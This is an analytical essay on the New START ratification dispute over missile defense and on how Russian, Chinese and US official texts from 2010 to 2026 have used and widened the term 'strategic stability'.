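The Senate approved the treaty on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26. Its resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contains much more text on missile defense than the treaty does. One Republican who helped negotiate the additions said he could call New START the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010". The Duma passed its ratification law on January 25, 2011, by 350 votes to 96. Deputies wanted to answer the Senate with a resolution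 of their own, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Ratifies New START* (2011). The Russian text is the State Duma's *New START Russian Ratification Law* (2011). Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* reproduces a State Department translation of the preceding draft, which has the same wording on these points.

| Subject | Treaty | Senate resolution | Russian law |
|---|---|---|---|
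| Weight of the preamble | Not specified | Imposes no legal obligation | Of "indisputable significance"; both sides must take it fully into account |
| Effect of defenses on offensive forces | "Current" defenses do not undermine them | Planned defenses "do not and will not threaten the strategic balance" | One side's defenses do not undermine the other's forces; the word "current" is missing |
| Growth of defenses | No limit, apart from the ban on converting launchers | Will continue; would not justify Russian withdrawal | May justify withdrawal if it significantly weakens Russia's forces |
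| New long-range non-nuclear weapons | Either side may raise a "new kind" of arm | Not "new kinds" unless they meet the treaty's existing definitions | The commission must settle the question before deployment |

In the preamble, the two governments made a factual claim about defenses as they stood in 2010, which could not become false later. The Duma copied the sentence into a list of conditions for carrying out the treaty but left out "current". That omission matters most because it turned the claim into a requirement for as long as the treaty lasted. The law then describes the preamble as containing understandings without which the treaty "would not have been concluded".

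The Senate changed the meaning in the other direction. Its resolution required Obama to tell Moscow, when the two sides exchanged their ratification documents, that the United States would continue with "all phases" of the European system, including the phase intended to have some capability against intercontinental missiles. The senators conceded that they could not limit Russia's sovereign right to withdraw, but they denied in advance that American defenses could ever give it a good reason to do so. They also declared that further limits on defenses were against the national interest, and that defenses could enhance strategic stability as more countries acquired missiles. George W. Bush had made a close version of this argument in 2001, but the Senate attached it to a treaty whose preamble warned that defenses would matter more as offensive forces shrank.

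The Senate's position on conventional weapons contradicts the preamble less than it appears to. The Senate found that conventional strategic-range weapons "not co-located with nuclear-armed systems" did not affect strategic stability with Russia. The preamble refers to the impact of conventional ballistic missiles, and the best-known proposal would have put those on submarines alongside nuclear ones, so the two positions can be reconciled. But the resolution also kept future boost-glide weapons out of the treaty unless they met the treaty's definitions, while the Duma went beyond the right to raise a question about such weapons and demanded that it be resolved before anyone deployed them.

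Antonov rejected the Senate's conclusion and its categorization of global prompt strike weapons. *Russia Forced to Develop Global Prompt Strike Weapons* (Antonov 2024, first published in 2013) describes them as "strategic offensive arms in non-nuclear configuration" and as a new factor of strategic stability. On that description, a glider with a conventional warhead belongs in the same negotiation as a nuclear missile.

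Spring, Groves and Cohen (2011) of the Heritage Foundation argued in *New START* that the draft Russian law was incompatible with the American understanding and that the two governments should therefore not exchange their ratification documents. They were right about the incompatibility, but their conclusion does not follow so easily, because the governments disagreed about the preamble and future weapons while agreeing on what the limits and inspections meant. Neither legislature could bind the other government. In Russia, Chernenko (2011) reported in *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved* that experts were gloomier and thought the lawmakers of both countries had "put the bomb under the treaty". The treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011.

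### Cooperation after Lisbon

Building European defenses together was one way for the two governments to keep the contradiction from mattering. At its Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO made defending its members' territory against missiles a task for the whole alliance, with Obama's phased system as the core, and invited Russia to cooperate. Medvedev accepted and proposed dividing the work by sector. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia.

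Ten days later he warned that "we will plunge into a new arms race" if the two sides did not set up a joint mechanism. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, quoted the threat and ridiculed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) took the choice more seriously and saw cooperation as a chance to demilitarize relations between Russia and the West. But it observed that neither Moscow nor Washington had yet made the basic political decisions that cooperation required.

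NATO and Russia never agreed on how to cooperate on missile defense. NATO would not depend on Russia to defend its members and wanted two separate systems that shared data. Moscow then asked for a legally binding guarantee that the interceptors would not be directed at its forces, backed by technical criteria such as their number, speed and location. The Obama administration instead offered political assurances and exchanges of information. A binding guarantee would have needed the consent of the Senate, which had just declared that it wanted no further limits on defenses.

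Albertson (2024), an American official who took part in the New START negotiation, mainly blames Moscow for the failure. He writes that Russia rejected many kinds of American offers on confidence-building measures and ended up with no insight into the defenses on its borders. In his account, Putin treated the ABM Treaty as the only acceptable model long after the United States had ruled it out, and turned down smaller agreements that would have made Russia safer. This criticism is strong on its own terms, because some information is more useful to a worried general staff than none.

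It is less convincing as an explanation of what Moscow wanted. Watching a test would show Russia what an interceptor could do that year, but Russia said it feared the interceptors of the 2020s. American offers of transparency did not address that fear, and Russian demands for a treaty did not take account of the Senate. Albertson himself describes missile defense as a wound that will make further agreements disproportionately difficult until the two sides treat it.

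On November 23, 2011, Medvedev said on television that if the European system went ahead, Russia would equip its ballistic missiles to penetrate defenses and station tactical missiles near Poland, and might leave New START. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) interpreted the speech more as a pre-election pause in diplomacy than as the end of improved relations. Elections were also affecting American diplomacy. In March 2012, an open microphone picked up Obama telling Medvedev that he would have more flexibility on missile defense after the November election.

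That May, the Russian military invited foreign officials to a conference in Moscow. According to Stefanovich, officers there used computer simulations to explain their concerns about the planned interceptors. The chief of the general staff, Nikolai Makarov, added that Russia might strike the European sites pre-emptively if a crisis worsened. His threat did not necessarily involve nuclear weapons, but it showed the kind of pressure to strike early that Schelling had described.

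On March 15, 2013, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that the United States was dropping the faster interceptor, and with it the fourth phase. He cited delays caused by funding cuts. The same day he announced 14 more interceptors to defend the American homeland, mostly against North Korea, which would raise the total from 30 to 44.

Russian officials replied that this was no concession and continued to ask for binding guarantees. Their response does not settle whether they had cared about the fourth phase, because Washington had removed the interceptors most relevant to Russian missiles from its European plans while adding others at home, and a later administration could revive whatever this one had cancelled. The response is as consistent with Albertson's view that the Russian government was attached to its grievances as it is with the view that Moscow wanted a limit and had received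 only a change of schedule.

### Whether the ambiguity was worth it

Ambiguity about missile defense was almost certainly necessary to get the treaty through the US Senate. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and received 71, so seven changed votes would have defeated it. A clear limit on interceptors would have lost it far more than seven. The Senate even added an understanding that the preamble, which limits nothing, imposed no legal obligation.

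The case is weaker for Russia. Medvedev had publicly made the link between offense and defense a condition, and a treaty that ignored it would have embarrassed him. Yet Putin had accepted the Moscow Treaty, which addressed defense only by referring to the Genoa statement. Albertson observes that Russian negotiators tend to hold a hard position until the last moment and then move quickly. Moscow also wanted limits on American forces while it rebuilt its own. It might have signed a treaty with a weaker preamble, though a text that denied the link would have been much harder to accept.

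"Ambiguity" also only partly describes what the two governments did. The preamble was ambiguous, but the unilateral statements were plain, and nobody in either government was deceived. The United States and Russia recorded their disagreement over defenses and went ahead with the reductions they agreed on.

The treaty fared better than the Russian experts had feared. Both sides met its limits by the February 2018 deadline. A month later Putin complained that the uncontrolled growth of American missile defenses was gradually devaluing New START, but he did not withdraw over this. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the immediate cause was the war in Ukraine.

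The dispute impeded the negotiations that should have followed New START. In June 2013 Obama proposed in Berlin to cut deployed strategic warheads by a further third, and Moscow turned him down. According to Acton, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had already said that Russia would make no more reductions unless the two sides dealt with everything that affected strategic stability, including missile defenses, non-nuclear strategic weapons and imbalances in conventional forces. On missile defense, he could cite the treaty, in which both presidents had agreed that the link between offensive and defensive arms would matter more with each reduction. On non-nuclear strategic weapons, he could cite the preamble's brief mention of conventional ballistic missiles, but nothing in New START supported his demand about conventional forces in general.

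## How Russian official texts widened the definition

Lavrov's demand about conventional forces was part of a broader Russian use of the term "strategic stability." From 2010 onward, Moscow connected the term with a growing number of subjects in its military doctrines, policy papers and joint statements with China. Some affect whether Russia could retaliate after a nuclear attack, while others concern alliances, propaganda and the survival of friendly governments. The documents seldom define the term, so the evidence for its broader meaning is often where it appears in the text.

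### The military doctrine of 2010

Russia adopted a new military doctrine (Russian Federation, 2010) on February 5, 2010, two months before Obama and Medvedev signed New START. The doctrine opens by defining eleven terms, including "military danger" and "large-scale war", but not strategic stability, which it mentions twice. The first mention lists one of Russia's tasks as "to maintain strategic stability and the nuclear deterrence potential at an adequate level", which is consistent with the narrow definition. The second is in the list of external dangers, where a single item covers both the destabilization of particular countries or regions and efforts to "undermine strategic stability".

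In *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell thinks this item probably refers to the "color revolutions", the protests that brought down governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004–05 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. If so, a change of government in a neighboring country could undermine strategic stability without affecting any missiles. But the doctrine names no countries, and the "and" leaves open whether destabilizing a state is a way of undermining strategic stability or a separate danger listed in the same item. The item is weak evidence for a new definition, although drafters who reserved the term for nuclear forces would have been unlikely to use it here.

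A separate item covers missile defense, the militarization of outer space and "strategic nonnuclear precision weapon systems". The doctrine describes missile defenses as upsetting the balance of nuclear missile forces and undermining "global stability". It does not use the term "strategic stability" here, although missile defense is the one subject in the list that certainly belonged to the 1990 concept. NATO expansion comes first among the dangers, and that item does not mention stability.

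The doctrine also distinguishes dangers, which could lead to a threat under certain conditions, from threats, which involve a real possibility of war. It lists missile defenses, precision weapons and NATO's expansion as dangers. The threats include disruption of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, early-warning systems and military command. McDowell notes that the United States shares the fear of such disruption. It creates crisis instability, because a government that is losing its ability to respond has a reason to fire while it still can. The doctrine therefore stayed close to the narrow definition when it described threats, the more urgent category.

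### Lavrov at the United Nations

In September 2011, Lavrov told the UN General Assembly that progress on nuclear reductions was "inseparable" from work on all aspects of "international security and strategic stability". In the passage McDowell quotes, he listed missile defense, strategic conventional arms, weapons in space and "qualitative and quantitative imbalances of conventional arms". The 2010 doctrine had grouped the first three together, but the imbalances were new.

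The doctrine can be used to defend this addition. In it, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack "when the very existence of the state is under threat", and warned that a conventional war could therefore become nuclear. A country with a weak army may face such a threat sooner, and Warner's wording of the narrow definition could cover this motive for using nuclear weapons.

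In the passage, Lavrov asked for the elimination of imbalances in general, without making this argument or saying how large an imbalance had to be before it mattered for nuclear war. He made nuclear reductions depend on both "international security" and "strategic stability", so it made little practical difference that he could be read as placing conventional forces under the first and not the second.

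### A change of wording in 2014

Putin approved the next doctrine on December 25, 2014, ten months after protests in Kyiv had toppled Ukraine's president and Russia had begun its seizure of Crimea. In this text the Russian Federation (2014) mostly replaced "strategic stability" with another phrase:

| Passage | 2010 doctrine | 2014 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Destabilization of states and regions | Listed with attempts to "undermine strategic stability" | Listed with "undermining of global and regional stability" |
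| Task paired with nuclear deterrence | Maintain "strategic stability" | Maintain "global and regional stability" |
| Effect of missile defenses | Undermine "global stability" | Undermine "global stability" |
| Aim of cooperation with other states | Strengthen "international security" | Strengthen "international security and strategic stability at global and regional levels" |

McDowell concludes that "global and regional stability" and "strategic stability" are interchangeable, and that Moscow therefore sees anything the 2014 doctrine presents as a threat to global and regional stability as a threat to strategic stability too. His best evidence is the task paired with nuclear deterrence, where "global and regional stability" replaces "strategic stability".

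Whether the phrases are interchangeable matters most for information operations. The 2014 doctrine added a danger to its list, the use of information and communication technologies against the sovereignty, political independence and territorial integrity of states, which it describes as threatening "international peace, security, global and regional stability". If the phrases are interchangeable, Russia made information operations part of strategic stability in 2014. But such lists are common in diplomatic documents, and this one has no connection with nuclear forces. The substitution in one sentence does not prove that the phrase means the same elsewhere.

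The only mention of "strategic stability", in the passage on cooperation, is new and broader than either mention in 2010. It bases strategic stability on international law and above all on the UN Charter. A reader who only counted mentions would make the opposite mistake and conclude that Russia had narrowed the concept, because the term appears once instead of twice and is no longer mentioned alongside the destabilization of states.

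The available English translation of the 2010 doctrine refers to "military dangers" and that of the 2014 doctrine to "military risks", but the Russian term is the same in both.

The changes in the subjects themselves are more reliable evidence. The new doctrine added the American "global strike concept" to the item on missile defense and precision weapons, and changed "militarization of outer space" to an "intention to place weapons in outer space". It tasked Russia with resisting attempts to gain military superiority through missile defenses, space weapons or strategic non-nuclear precision weapons. It still allowed for joint missile defenses with Russia as an equal participant. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) observed that Moscow now saw global strike and non-nuclear strategic weapons, along with missile defense, as key risks to its nuclear deterrent. It warned that Russian officials might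 overreact to them, as Gorbachev had to SDI.

The doctrine listed a new political danger, the establishment of hostile regimes in neighboring states, "including by overthrowing legitimate state administration bodies". This was an obvious reference to Ukraine. But the doctrine did not connect this danger to strategic stability or any other kind of stability.

### The broad definition of 2016

Putin and Xi Jinping widened the definition much more explicitly in the joint statement on global strategic stability that they signed in Beijing on June 25, 2016. They described strategic stability as a state of international relations and objected to treating it as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. Politically, stability required countries to observe international law on the use of force, respect one another's interests and stay out of one another's domestic affairs. Militarily, it required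 them to keep no more forces than they needed for their security and to avoid steps that others would see as threatening, such as forming or enlarging alliances.

This definition is close to the broadest of Warner's three senses. Gorbachev proposed something similar to George H. W. Bush in July 1991, but Bush did not take it up. By 2016 Moscow had found a partner willing to sign such a definition.

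Russia's foreign policy concept, published later that year, was more conventional. According to McDowell, it described new weapons, missile defenses and weapons in space as threats to strategic stability and expressed a wish for further arms control. It also treated relations with other countries, especially nuclear-armed ones, as a factor in that stability. Nuclear reductions would have to take into account "all factors affecting global strategic stability, without exception". Unlike Lavrov's 2011 list, this formula was open-ended, so Moscow could add a subject to the agenda without changing its stated policy. In later negotiations the same approach became the "security equation".

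The information security doctrine of December 2016 explicitly linked information technology to strategic stability. McDowell points out that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would fall under the narrow definition. But the doctrine also covered cross-border information used for geopolitical or military-political ends, and Russia's "information sovereignty". Foreign broadcasts or social media campaigns could count as breaches of that sovereignty, though neither makes missiles more vulnerable.

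The Russian-Chinese statement of June 2019 gave more attention to arms control treaties. At the time, the United States was leaving the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the future of New START was uncertain. The statement's focus on weapons does not necessarily mean that Russia had narrowed its definition.

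### Strategic deterrence

Russian military texts also use the similar-sounding term *strategic deterrence* (*strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*). In the West, "strategic deterrence" usually means deterrence by nuclear weapons. Fink (2017), in *The Evolving Russian Concept of Strategic Deterrence*, describes the Russian version as a range of measures that Russia intends to use continuously, in peace and in war:

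1. non-military measures, such as diplomacy and information campaigns;
2. conventional measures, from exercises and higher readiness to strikes with precision weapons;
3. nuclear measures, from threats and alerts to nuclear use.

*Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025) traces how this combination developed. When the Soviet Union dissolved, its doctrine ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Between 1993 and 2003, Russian military theorists extended nuclear deterrence to conventional wars of any size and accepted that Russia might use nuclear weapons first, either to prevent such a war or to make the enemy stop. From the 2000s they added conventional and non-military means of deterrence, partly because Russia's conventional forces were improving and partly because Moscow was more concerned with local and hybrid conflicts than with a large war with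 NATO. With these other means available, Russia raised its threshold for nuclear use in 2010.

The 2010 and 2014 doctrines contain nearly identical sentences on the use of precision weapons as a "forceful" measure of strategic deterrence, although Fink credits the 2014 doctrine with introducing this measure. The 2014 doctrine added a formal definition of a "system of non-nuclear deterrence", made up of foreign policy, military and military-technical measures to prevent aggression.

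Strategic deterrence and strategic stability both came to include nuclear, conventional and non-military elements in Russian usage, so they are easy to confuse. Deterrence is something one side does to the other, while stability is a condition of their relationship and depends on the incentives of both. A state can therefore strengthen its deterrence while making the relationship less stable.

Fink gives several examples of how this could happen. In a crisis, Russia might move nuclear warheads out of central storage to show resolve, but some Russian writers worry that this would draw attention to the warheads' vulnerability. Russia might also strike a few military or economic targets with conventional missiles to inflict "deterrent damage" and persuade the enemy to stop. Many of those missiles can also carry nuclear warheads, and Russian writers give little attention to the possibility that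 the enemy would mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

The doctrines of 2010 and 2014 thus list other countries' strategic precision weapons as a danger but provide for using Russia's own for deterrence. Moscow can partly defend this position. By Fink's account, Russia had too few of these weapons to threaten the full range of Western military targets, so its theorists planned limited strikes. Russian officials, by contrast, feared a large conventional Western attack on their nuclear forces. This asymmetry was real in 2017, but the defense depends on the number of weapons and their targets, and it would weaken as Russia's arsenal grew.

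Russia's published nuclear policy brings the concepts of nuclear deterrence and strategic stability closer together. In 2010 Medvedev signed the military doctrine and a separate document on nuclear deterrence, which remained secret. In June 2020 Putin published that document's successor, the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. It lists missile defenses, non-nuclear precision and hypersonic weapons, and strike weapons in space among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralize. All of these were already familiar from arguments about strategic stability. The November 2024 version added the creation or expansion of alliances that brings their military infrastructure closer to Russia's borders.

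Russia had by then gone from complaining generally about NATO's expansion to officially giving its nuclear weapons the role of countering it. That does not mean Russia would use them if another country joined the alliance, because the conditions for nuclear use are in a separate list. The 2024 version also loosened those conditions. For a conventional attack, the condition changed from a threat to the existence of the state to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Minic sees the revision as part of an effort, begun in 2023, to restore the credibility of Russian deterrence after the setbacks in Ukraine, and argues that it mainly serves Moscow's ambitions in the former Soviet states and Eastern Europe. He notes that some experts consider the revision less significant.

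### The statements of 2025 and 2026 with China

The fullest recent Russian text on strategic stability is another joint statement, which Putin and Xi issued in Moscow on May 8, 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) begins with the principle that no state should seek security at the expense of others. It lists the "highly destabilizing expansion" of alliances close to the borders of nuclear-armed states among the most pressing risks. Putin and Xi had already objected to NATO's enlargement in Russia and China's *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022* (2022), but the 2025 statement is devoted to stability and presents the expansion of alliances as a strategic risk.

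Much of what follows is a first-strike argument that Schelling would have recognized. The two governments describe an opponent that uses precision conventional weapons, alone or with nuclear ones, to destroy most of a country's nuclear forces, and then relies on missile defenses to stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Missiles with short flight times, based near the target country, would make the first strike easier. The argument stays within the narrow definition because conventional weapons, forward bases and missile defenses matter in it only for their effect on retaliation.

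The statement applies this reasoning to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan to defend the United States with interceptors on the ground and in space. Putin and Xi called the plan a complete rejection of the "inseparable interrelationship" between strategic offensive and defensive arms. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (2025) presented this as a tougher version of their earlier criticism. Golden Dome gave them more to criticize than earlier plans had because, as the statement points out, it is also meant to stop missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries." Earlier American governments had insisted that their defenses were not directed at Russia.

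Other parts of the statement go beyond weapons. Putin and Xi say that nuclear-armed states should remove the "root causes" of their disputes, and that efforts to reduce nuclear risk cannot last while some of these states encroach on the core interests of others. They also say that preventing crises should take priority over trying to "manage" them. This reverses the usual order of stability theory, in which survivable forces matter most when political relations are bad. It is closer to the Soviet position at the 1958 Geneva conference, where the Soviet Union wanted to discuss the causes of tension.

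The statement is joint, so it is imperfect evidence of what Moscow alone means by the term. It says that AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, "undermine[s] strategic stability" by supporting nuclear forces from Australian territory, which is more obviously a Chinese concern. It does not mention information operations or imbalances in conventional forces, both prominent in Russian documents. Its one sentence on the military use of artificial intelligence calls for more cooperation and does not describe AI as a factor in strategic stability.

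On May 20, 2026, three months after New START expired, Putin and Xi issued another statement in Beijing, where Xi had hosted Trump only a week earlier (Lee and Wang, 2026, *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US*). According to the summary in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, the statement credits New START with helping to maintain strategic stability. It regrets that Washington did not follow Russia's proposal to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily, and repeats the objections to Golden Dome and to short-flight missiles near other countries' borders.

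The same summary condemns military strikes on sovereign states, the killing of their leaders and efforts at regime change as violations of international law, not as threats to strategic stability. In this respect the newest text uses the term more carefully than the 2016 statement did. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, focused more on the politics and considered this the first time China had publicly endorsed the key elements of Russia's hostile policy toward Europe, including criticism of European plans to strengthen nuclear and conventional deterrence.

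### What Russia added, and when

The table shows where the documents discussed so far, including those Moscow signed with Washington, first link each subject to strategic stability.

| Date | Subject | Text | Wording or content | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | Weapons in space | US-Soviet agreement to open talks | Nuclear and space talks aimed at "strengthening strategic stability" | Retaliation, where the weapons are interceptors or could attack warning satellites |
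| June 1990 | Missile defense | US-Soviet joint statement | "Appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" | Retaliation |
| July 2009 | Conventional precision strike | US-Russian Joint Understanding | Long-range ballistic missiles "in a non-nuclear configuration" | Retaliation, if the weapons can destroy nuclear forces |
| February 2010 | Political destabilization | Russian military doctrine | Attempts to "destabilize the situation in individual states and regions" | Broader security |
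| September 2011 | Conventional force imbalances | Lavrov's UN address | "Qualitative and quantitative imbalances of conventional arms" | Broader security, unless tied to nuclear use |
| June 2016 | Alliance enlargement | Russian-Chinese joint statement | Enlarging alliances as a step that others see as threatening | Broader security, except where allies host relevant weapons |
| December 2016 | Information operations | Russian information security doctrine | Cross-border information used for geopolitical and military-political ends | Broader security, except for attacks on nuclear command |

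Missile defense was already part of the 1990 US-Soviet definition, so it is not a Russian addition. Soviet diplomats had argued since 1983 that a defense can weaken retaliation. Russia still makes that argument but has strengthened the wording over time. The "appropriate relationship" of 1990 became an "interrelationship" in New START and an "inseparable" one in 2025, when Moscow and Beijing also called it a central principle of strategic stability.

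Washington had also accepted space weapons and conventional strike as subjects for discussion under the heading of strategic stability, so neither is a purely Russian addition. Russia then extended conventional strike from conventionally armed ballistic missiles to strategic precision weapons in general, which would include cruise missiles and gliders. This extension widened the definition, but it follows from the narrow one, because a destroyed silo is equally useless whatever kind of weapon hit it.

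The United States had not agreed to any of the four later entries. Three of them can affect nuclear incentives in particular cases. A state whose army is close to defeat may have a reason to use nuclear weapons, a new ally may host missiles that can reach Russian command posts, and a cyberattack may disable early warning. Russian texts sometimes make these connections, as the 2025 statement does for alliances, and sometimes only list the subject as a grievance. None of them explains how destabilizing governments would give anyone a reason to launch a nuclear first strike.

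## How US official texts have used the term

American documents also use "strategic stability" loosely. In the usual account, Russia broadened the concept while the United States narrowed it to nuclear weapons. McDowell compared the Russian doctrines with two American Nuclear Posture Reviews, the Pentagon's periodic statements of nuclear policy, and found instead that both countries' understandings broadened between 2010 and 2020. Which account fits better depends on whether one looks at what Washington called strategic stability or at what it was willing to negotiate.

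### The Nuclear Posture Review of 2010

The best evidence for a narrow American definition is the review that the Obama administration published on April 6, 2010, two days before Obama signed New START. Acton counted the words "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text. The drafters did not define them, but they mostly attached them to measures that would give each side less reason to strike first or build more weapons:

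- Each American land-based missile would carry a single warhead.
- Better command and communication systems would give the president more time to judge whether a warning of attack was false.
- The United States would develop no new nuclear warheads and would rely on refurbishing existing designs.

The Navy would also retire its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile. McDowell argues that this made a conventional Tomahawk strike less likely to look like a nuclear one, but adds that the Navy gave up little, because submarine-launched ballistic missiles could do the same job. He is similarly cautious about the single-warhead rule, which left room under New START's limits for more warheads on submarines and, like the same principle in 1990, suited American forces.

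The review also uses the term more broadly. According to Acton, the administration argued that the treaty banning nuclear tests would "strengthen strategic stability" by making nuclear weapons less prominent in other countries' defense plans, and that American nuclear weapons helped promote stability "globally and in key regions". McDowell quotes the broadest passage, which calls "enduring alliances and broad-based political relationships" the foundation of strategic stability and security. Six years later, Putin and Xi named the enlargement of alliances as a threat to strategic stability.

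Even the American text with the strongest claim to a narrow definition made stability depend on a general political condition. Its remark about alliances could be read narrowly, as a point about preventing arms races, because the administration argued elsewhere in the review that allies who trust American protection do not need their own nuclear weapons. But "broad-based political relationships" is hard to fit into that reading.

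### Defenses as a subject for explanation

In the 2010 review, the Obama administration proposed high-level talks with Russia on strategic stability. The administration would explain that US missile defenses and any future conventional long-range ballistic missiles were meant for regional threats, not for Russia. In return, it wanted Russia to explain its nuclear modernization and doctrine, and to discuss steps that might ease American worries about its shorter-range nuclear weapons. McDowell interprets the plan as an attempt to bring Russia's understanding of stability into line with the American one.

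US policy narrowed mainly on missile defense. In 1990 the United States promised to keep negotiating about defenses. By 2010 it still wanted to remove first-strike incentives, but it was willing only to describe its missile defenses to Russia, not to negotiate over them. The Senate took the same position in December 2010.

Later administrations also declined to offer limits on missile defenses. In its Missile Defense Review of January 2019, the Trump administration ruled out any limit on the defenses it needed against hostile small states. The Biden administration's review of October 2022 moved closer to the Russian argument by recognizing an interrelationship between strategic offensive and defensive systems. It suggested that more openness about both could reduce the risk of conflict, but it offered no limits. The Obama and Biden administrations thus accepted that defenses are relevant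 to strategic stability but refused to negotiate limits on them, which narrowed the agenda for talks more than the concept itself.

According to the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, the January 2010 Ballistic Missile Defense Review stated that the United States could reduce the role of nuclear weapons in defending its allies "by increasing the role of missile defenses and other capabilities". By American standards, relying less on nuclear weapons was good for stability. McDowell observes that it had the opposite effect on Russia, because the substitutes were the systems Moscow considered most destabilizing, which made Russian programs to defeat them seem more necessary. This criticism holds even if the interceptors could not have stopped many Russian missiles, because arms-race stability suffers if the other side believes in the threat and builds against it.

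US official texts were less consistent about conventional weapons. In 2010, the Senate declared that conventional weapons based separately from nuclear ones did not affect stability with Russia. But in the Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, the Trump administration announced that it might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command systems and their early-warning systems. Russia published a similar condition in 2020. These policies imply that a conventional strike on either country's nuclear command posts could lead to nuclear war.

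### McDowell's comparison

McDowell's case that the American definition broadened depends mostly on the 2018 review. McDowell counted only six uses of the term "strategic stability" in about a hundred pages, three of them in the executive summary. Acton's figure of 49 is not comparable because it includes every use of "stable", "stability" and "instability", so the difference between the two counts does not show that the Trump administration had lost interest in the subject.

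The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review aimed to convince Russia that it had no advantage that would let it expect to benefit from "non-nuclear aggression or limited nuclear escalation". It described correcting Russian misperceptions about this as important to "maintaining deterrence in Europe and strategic stability". To that end, it announced a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, eight years after Obama's Pentagon had decided to retire the previous one.

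Half of that sentence fits the narrow definition. Warner's wording covers any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and a Russian government that expects to win a war by using one or two of them has such an incentive. Acton also treats limited nuclear use by a frightened state, meant to scare its opponent into backing down, as a form of crisis instability, and thinks it much more likely than an all-out first strike. The half about non-nuclear aggression goes beyond the narrow definition, because it makes strategic stability depend on deterring conventional war.

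McDowell explains the change by suggesting that the 2018 review "seemed to be based on" Christopher Ford's interpretation of the term. Ford, the assistant secretary of state who presented the review in a speech in May 2018, had defined strategic stability in a 2013 book chapter as a situation in which no power has a significant incentive to change its position relative to another by armed force. That is close to Warner's middle sense, the absence of armed conflict. The review's usage does resemble Ford's definition, but McDowell gives no evidence that the drafters used the chapter, and an official's academic writing from five years earlier is weak evidence of what a Pentagon document means.

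The comparison has larger problems. For Russia, McDowell read six texts, on subjects from foreign policy to information security, but for the United States he analyzed only the two Nuclear Posture Reviews, one from the Obama administration and one from the Trump administration. A document about nuclear weapons will naturally discuss stability in nuclear terms, so his finding that Americans paid little attention to political factors may partly reflect his choice of texts. A National Security Strategy, which covers foreign policy as a whole, would have been a fairer match for the Russian foreign policy concept. With only one review from each administration, it is also hard to tell a national trend from a difference between the two presidents.

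McDowell also treats the conditions under which a government might use nuclear weapons as evidence of how it defines stability. He notes, for example, that by one count the 2018 review mentions deterring conventional attacks at least thirty times. That shows a larger role for nuclear weapons in American deterrence, which may well have made crises more dangerous, as he argues, but it does not show that the administration had redefined strategic stability, just as the growth of Russian "strategic deterrence" does not show that Moscow had.

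McDowell's conclusions are not entirely consistent. At the start of the chapter he writes that both countries' understandings broadened, but at the end he describes the Russian conception as "relatively constant" and the American one as covering only nuclear weapons. His two descriptions of the American view can be partly reconciled. The documents he cites support the more limited claim that in 2018 Washington still relied heavily on nuclear weapons to preserve stability, but had come to want them to prevent war in general, not just nuclear use.

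The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 moved back toward the narrow definition. It stressed arms control and measures to reduce nuclear risk, and cancelled the new naval cruise missile. It also warned that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers, Russia and China, which would put new stress on stability. Although the review considered more countries, it still treated stability mainly as a matter of nuclear forces. This return toward the narrow definition is another reason to doubt that the 2018 wording was part of a steady American trend.

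### The Eurasian landmass

The broadest recent American usage is in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published in November 2025. It uses the term three times in its section on Europe:

1. American diplomacy should "reestablish conditions of strategic stability across the Eurasian landmass" and reduce the risk of conflict between Russia and European states.
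2. A quick end to the fighting in Ukraine would help to stabilize European economies, prevent the war from escalating or spreading, and "reestablish strategic stability with Russia".
3. Policy toward Europe should prioritize "stability within Europe and strategic stability with Russia".

The strategy does not define "strategic stability." The section that uses the term mentions nuclear weapons only once, as the exception to Europe's military advantage over Russia, and does not mention first-strike incentives or survivable forces. In 1990 the term described a relationship between two nuclear forces. Because the strategy applies it to the Eurasian landmass, a peaceful regional order is a much more plausible meaning.

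The lists allow a more cautious reading, however. In each, the White House names strategic stability separately from a related aim, such as avoiding a war between Russia and Europe or calming Europe itself. It may have meant the nuclear relationship with Moscow, which a ceasefire would make easier to repair. This reading fits the two references to Russia but not the one to Eurasia. The Russian doctrine of 2010 was ambiguous in the same way, so if its item on destabilized states counts as evidence of a broad Russian definition, the American passage should count as evidence of a broad American one.

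Two months later, the Pentagon applied the term to a different country, China. The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, issued by the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and dated January 23, promises wider contacts with the Chinese military "with a focus on supporting strategic stability with Beijing", along with "deconfliction and de-escalation, more generally". *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this promise as one of the document's first concrete steps on China. The words "more generally" suggest that the Pentagon sees strategic stability as something more specific than avoiding clashes, though it does not say what. The strategy's section on Russia describes the world's largest nuclear arsenal but does not use the term, although New START was less than two weeks from expiring.

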